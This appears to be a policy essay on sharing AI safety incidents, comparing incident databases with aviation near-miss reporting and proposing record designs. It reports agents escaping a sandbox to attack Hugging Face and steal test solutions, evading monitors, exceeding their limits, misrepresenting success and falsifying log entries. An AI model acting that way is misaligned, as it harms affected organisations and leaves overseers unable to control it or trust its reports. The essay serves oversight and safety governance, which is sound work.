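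If a test case ends up in a model's training data, the model may learn to behave well in that test without becoming any safer. Developers can put a unique string of characters in every file so that others can filter those files out of their training data. They can also keep some variants private, with the same trigger but different websites and tasks, to check whether an improvement is real.

A detailed test could also teach someone how to carry out an attack. Other developers rarely need the working exploit, because they can study the same behaviour with an invented flaw in a simulated server. When they need details of the real flaw, the sender can restrict them to named recipients under a red label until the software's maker has fixed it.

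A new industry body might set common rules for these exchanges. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, and its standards would reportedly cover how companies report safety incidents (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies have not said how it would enforce them. A shared format for test cases would be a useful early project. OpenAI found the 2025 exercise fairly easy to run but wanted more standard testing software, which it thought government institutes and other independent evaluators could help provide.

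### When the lesson is enough

Developers can reasonably argue that competitors need only the lesson and the fix. An airline can replace a faulty part without hearing the cockpit recording, and most companies install a software update without studying the attack behind it. After Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, any other developer could have acted on the advice to check that the test environment is really offline. Sharing only that advice would have been quick and would have exposed no private data or trade secrets.

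Sharing only conclusions works well when the cause is simple and the recipient can check the fix. It works less well when the fault lies in the model's behaviour, because the developer may have misunderstood the fault, as Anthropic did at first. A competitor that had received only Anthropic's July explanation would have fixed its network settings and had little reason to test whether its own models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. With a test case, it could have looked for the bias even while Anthropic's explanation was wrong.

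## Recording incidents and near misses in shared databases

A test case helps a developer that already knows which failure to look for. Somebody has to collect incidents in one place to notice that the same failure keeps happening at different companies. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but they mostly summarise news stories and company announcements, so they leave out much of what investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack.

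### One attack in three databases

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* has a two-sentence description of the attack, six editor's notes, a list of the organisations and systems involved, and links to 12 company statements, news articles and other reports. The editor inferred the listed date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's first statement, but Hugging Face later traced the agents' actions back to 9 July. The entry lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. It leaves out a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs whose account the agents also compromised, though one linked article is about that customer.

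The 12 reports don't include METR's investigation, and the entry has no logs or transcripts attached. Those remain with Hugging Face and OpenAI.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, and use three of its articles to write the summary and labels. The monitor adds new articles to an entry for four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

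This probably helps explain why the Hugging Face attack has at least seven conflicting entries. The first, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), predates OpenAI's admission and doesn't name a developer. A day later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classified the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, while most of the others classify it as harm to property. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the hack to 22 July, nine days after it ended. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists ChatGPT as the AI system.

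The opposite mistake is to combine separate incidents in a single entry, as the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) does with incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more selective. It covers cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its 44 cases predate the Hugging Face attack. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its limits and how hard it tried to hide this.

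| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | METR's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | News, company statements, public submissions | News articles | METR's tests, developers' publications, confidential reports |
| Who prepares them | Human editors | Language models | METR staff, with AI help in searching and grading |
| Main fields | Description, date, developer, system, harmed parties, linked reports | Summary, country, industry, affected groups, type of harm | Description, overreach score, deception score |
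| Size | Numbering above 1,700 | About 17,600 in mid-September 2026 | 44 |
| Raw record | None with the Hugging Face entry | None, only news articles | Transcripts from METR's own tests |

The sizes of the databases aren't comparable, because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts hazards as well as incidents. Its hazards in September included a UN official's call for regulation and a warning from China's security minister. These are opinions about future risk, not near misses, which are events that happened.

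### What the entries can and cannot show

Even a small collection can reveal a recurring failure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been stuck on impossible tasks. METR's cases gave developers a good reason to test what agents do when they can't succeed, though no one could have predicted the attack from those cases.

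The same cases can't show which company's models misbehave most. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more, or Anthropic may describe more of their failures. METR's own tests don't provide a rate either, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions and included only the ones it thought most interesting.

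An editor's interests can also create a cluster of entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched the local news for earlier cases. The resulting entries record incidents that the international press had mostly ignored, but Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs.

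To estimate a rate, an analyst needs to know how much people use AI and what share of incidents they report. The number of reports is roughly

reports = sessions × incidents per session × share reported

In this invented example, reports double while AI becomes safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 16 million |
| Incidents per session | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
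| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share reported | 5% | 12.5% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

A new reporting form or a few famous cases could easily cause such a change. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that agents had become twice as dangerous, even though incidents had fallen by a fifth and the rate per session had halved.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but total AI news is the wrong number to divide by, since the share could fall just because journalists are writing more about investment or elections. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* carefully describes its results as changes in media coverage.

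Researchers can measure a rate by examining every session in a defined set, or a random sample of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2% of the coding sessions studied, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Those figures apply only to similar sessions, but they have a known denominator, which none of the three databases can provide.

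Analysts sometimes use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents both have missed. If one contains 60 incidents, another contains 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The databases hold 80 distinct incidents between them, so both have missed about 20. This works only if incidents in one database are no more likely than other incidents to appear in the second. AI databases draw on many of the same newspapers, so their overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

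### How US aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew. According to the magazine Flying, the crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975, because the industry had no general way of sharing such information.

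Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they think compromised safety. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and its other publications describe how a report becomes a public record:

1. **Confidential narrative.** The reporter describes the event in their own words and fills in a few standard fields.
2. **Expert screening.** Analysts record basic facts about every report, such as the month, location, aircraft type and kind of event. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones need full analysis. If they see an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.
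3. **Call-back.** An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something and add the answer to the record.
4. **Removal of identities.** NASA removes names, companies and other identifying details. AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that airports appear as "ZZZ", which has become an in-joke among pilots.
5. **Public entry.** Analysts code the selected reports with standard categories and add them to a database that anyone can search.

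The reporter also gets limited immunity from penalties. Besides the ten-day deadline and the exclusion of crimes and accidents, immunity requires that the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years (NASA, 2021). A pilot therefore can't repeatedly break rules and escape punishment by filing reports.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. In 2016 it received 91,970 reports, or about 7,700 a month (NASA, 2017). There may be more flights now, or more people may know about the system, so the rise of at least 30% doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous.

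NASA warns that it can't fully measure these biases. Near collisions may appear more common in one area simply because pilots there know about the system and are more willing to report. Reporters who want immunity probably send in more rule violations than equipment faults. NASA therefore treats the number of reported events as the minimum that happened. The OECD's count for the Hugging Face attack can't be treated as a minimum, because one event produced several entries.

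Near misses are useful because they often have the same causes as accidents but are much more common, and the people involved can usually explain what happened. People also have less reason to fear a lawsuit when nobody was hurt. But they may still fear their employer or regulator, which is why NASA runs the US aviation reporting system. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the FAA began a reporting programme in April 1975 but decided that more people would report if NASA received and processed the raw data. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes NASA as a "third party" with no regulatory or enforcement authority. The FAA still pays for the system, so a regulator can fund a neutral body without seeing who reports to it.

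### Near misses in AI

AI still has no widely adopted equivalent. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but it depends heavily on news reports, which would rarely cover an agent that opened a live government form and then stopped.

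An AI version of the aviation system could take reports from individual engineers, contractors and users as well as companies. When OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board on 27 June, one of them could have sent a short confidential report to a neutral body. An analyst there might have asked what the agents were telling one another. The analyst might not have acted before the attack two weeks later, but another developer could have received a warning about the same behaviour.

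Human reports would also catch problems that automatic monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The aviation system works without flight-recorder data because a pilot can explain what happened and why. An AI agent's explanation of its own behaviour is much less reliable, and the engineer who noticed the behaviour may not know the cause. An AI near-miss report should therefore identify the relevant transcript and who holds it, even if the neutral body never reads it.

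In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames companies' reluctance to share incidents on fear of lawsuits. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but after eight years few do. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, since they already have procedures for sharing security data and the politics are easier. A bill introduced in June, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and seek a path to federal incident reporting.

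Starting a shared database with security incidents is practical, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. But Anthropic's visa form incident might not, because the model compromised no government system. The database should therefore also accept control incidents from the start, or it would miss many early signs that agents ignore their limits.

### Designing the record

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. They warn that broad or vague duties could discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. Voluntary reporting suits near misses if reports are quick to file and offer some protection. However, the database would be a poor measure of how common near misses are, because companies would choose which ones to report.

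A report needs both fixed fields and free text. Fixed fields let an analyst find every case involving, for example, a failed practice page, but only if the designers thought to include that field. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", and that changing the categories makes old and new entries hard to compare. If the database keeps the original narrative, analysts can apply new categories later. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) already does this, using language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into several sets of categories.

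The cause field should be optional at first, because a compulsory one would force the developer to guess. One existing set of categories lets editors mark a cause as "known" or "potential". A good record would also name whoever proposed the cause and keep earlier versions. The AI Incident Database already updates its entries. On 24 July, the notes in *インシデント 1604*, a Japanese version of its Hugging Face entry, were mainly about the timeline. The later English version also describes the agents' methods. The illustration below shows how a more structured record of the attack could have developed.

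| Field | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' developer | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Affected organisations | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, a Modal Labs customer and others |
| Reason for the attack | Blank | Potential: to steal test solutions (OpenAI) | Potential: to steal solutions (OpenAI); to learn how the scorer worked (METR) |
| Evidence and holder | Log of over 17,000 actions (Hugging Face) | The same log; transcripts (OpenAI) | The same log; about 1,300 transcripts that METR has examined (OpenAI) |

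The last row could also include a hash of each file, so that the evidence could stay sealed but nobody could alter it unnoticed.

Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a failure that happens repeatedly. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts, while the OECD has at least seven entries for one attack. Records could avoid this inconsistency by listing the number of runs, harmful actions and affected organisations separately. Anthropic's visa form case would then be one incident with 20 submissions and one affected department. Editors should also combine reports about the same event before publishing totals, as NASA's analysts do.

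The public could search the summaries, while approved researchers and developers could also search the technical fields. Regulators in other sectors should have access too. A health regulator, for example, might recognise a dangerous pattern that an AI specialist would miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that existing authorities could address some of the risks that incident reports uncover without a new AI law.

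### Should the database store transcripts?

The best argument for storing transcripts centrally is that investigators may later learn to look for something new. METR found no case among its 44 in which an agent had effectively erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs. In August, METR discovered that agents in the Hugging Face attack had written false entries in their transcripts or logs. METR could search its own 18 cases again for similar entries, but it would probably need the developers' help for most of the other 26. MIT categorises news summaries, and categorising them again wouldn't reveal anything the journalists didn't know.

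A central archive would also be an attractive target for hackers. Besides accidentally exposing private-model data, METR had another security failure in March, when a software fault disabled the login check on a dashboard that a researcher had put online and an outsider stole a key to METR's account for public models. The key gave no access to sensitive data, but an archive of transcripts from every developer would contain private conversations and working attack methods.

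The developer would normally keep its own copy, so the archive would add to the risk of a leak. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that a transcript leaks within ten years is about 18% with one copy (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 33% with two (1 − 0.98²⁰). Developers might also respond by recording less.

For most incidents, it would be better to leave the transcripts with the developer and have the database store only a summary, a hash, the developer's name and the date until which the developer must keep the transcripts. When researchers identify a new type of failure, the database's staff could ask every developer holding transcripts to run the same search and return the matches. The developers would control the search, so the staff should sometimes check a random sample themselves. For the few most serious incidents, an independent custodian should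 keep an encrypted copy, because the developer might lose the evidence, go out of business or have a strong reason to make the search fail.
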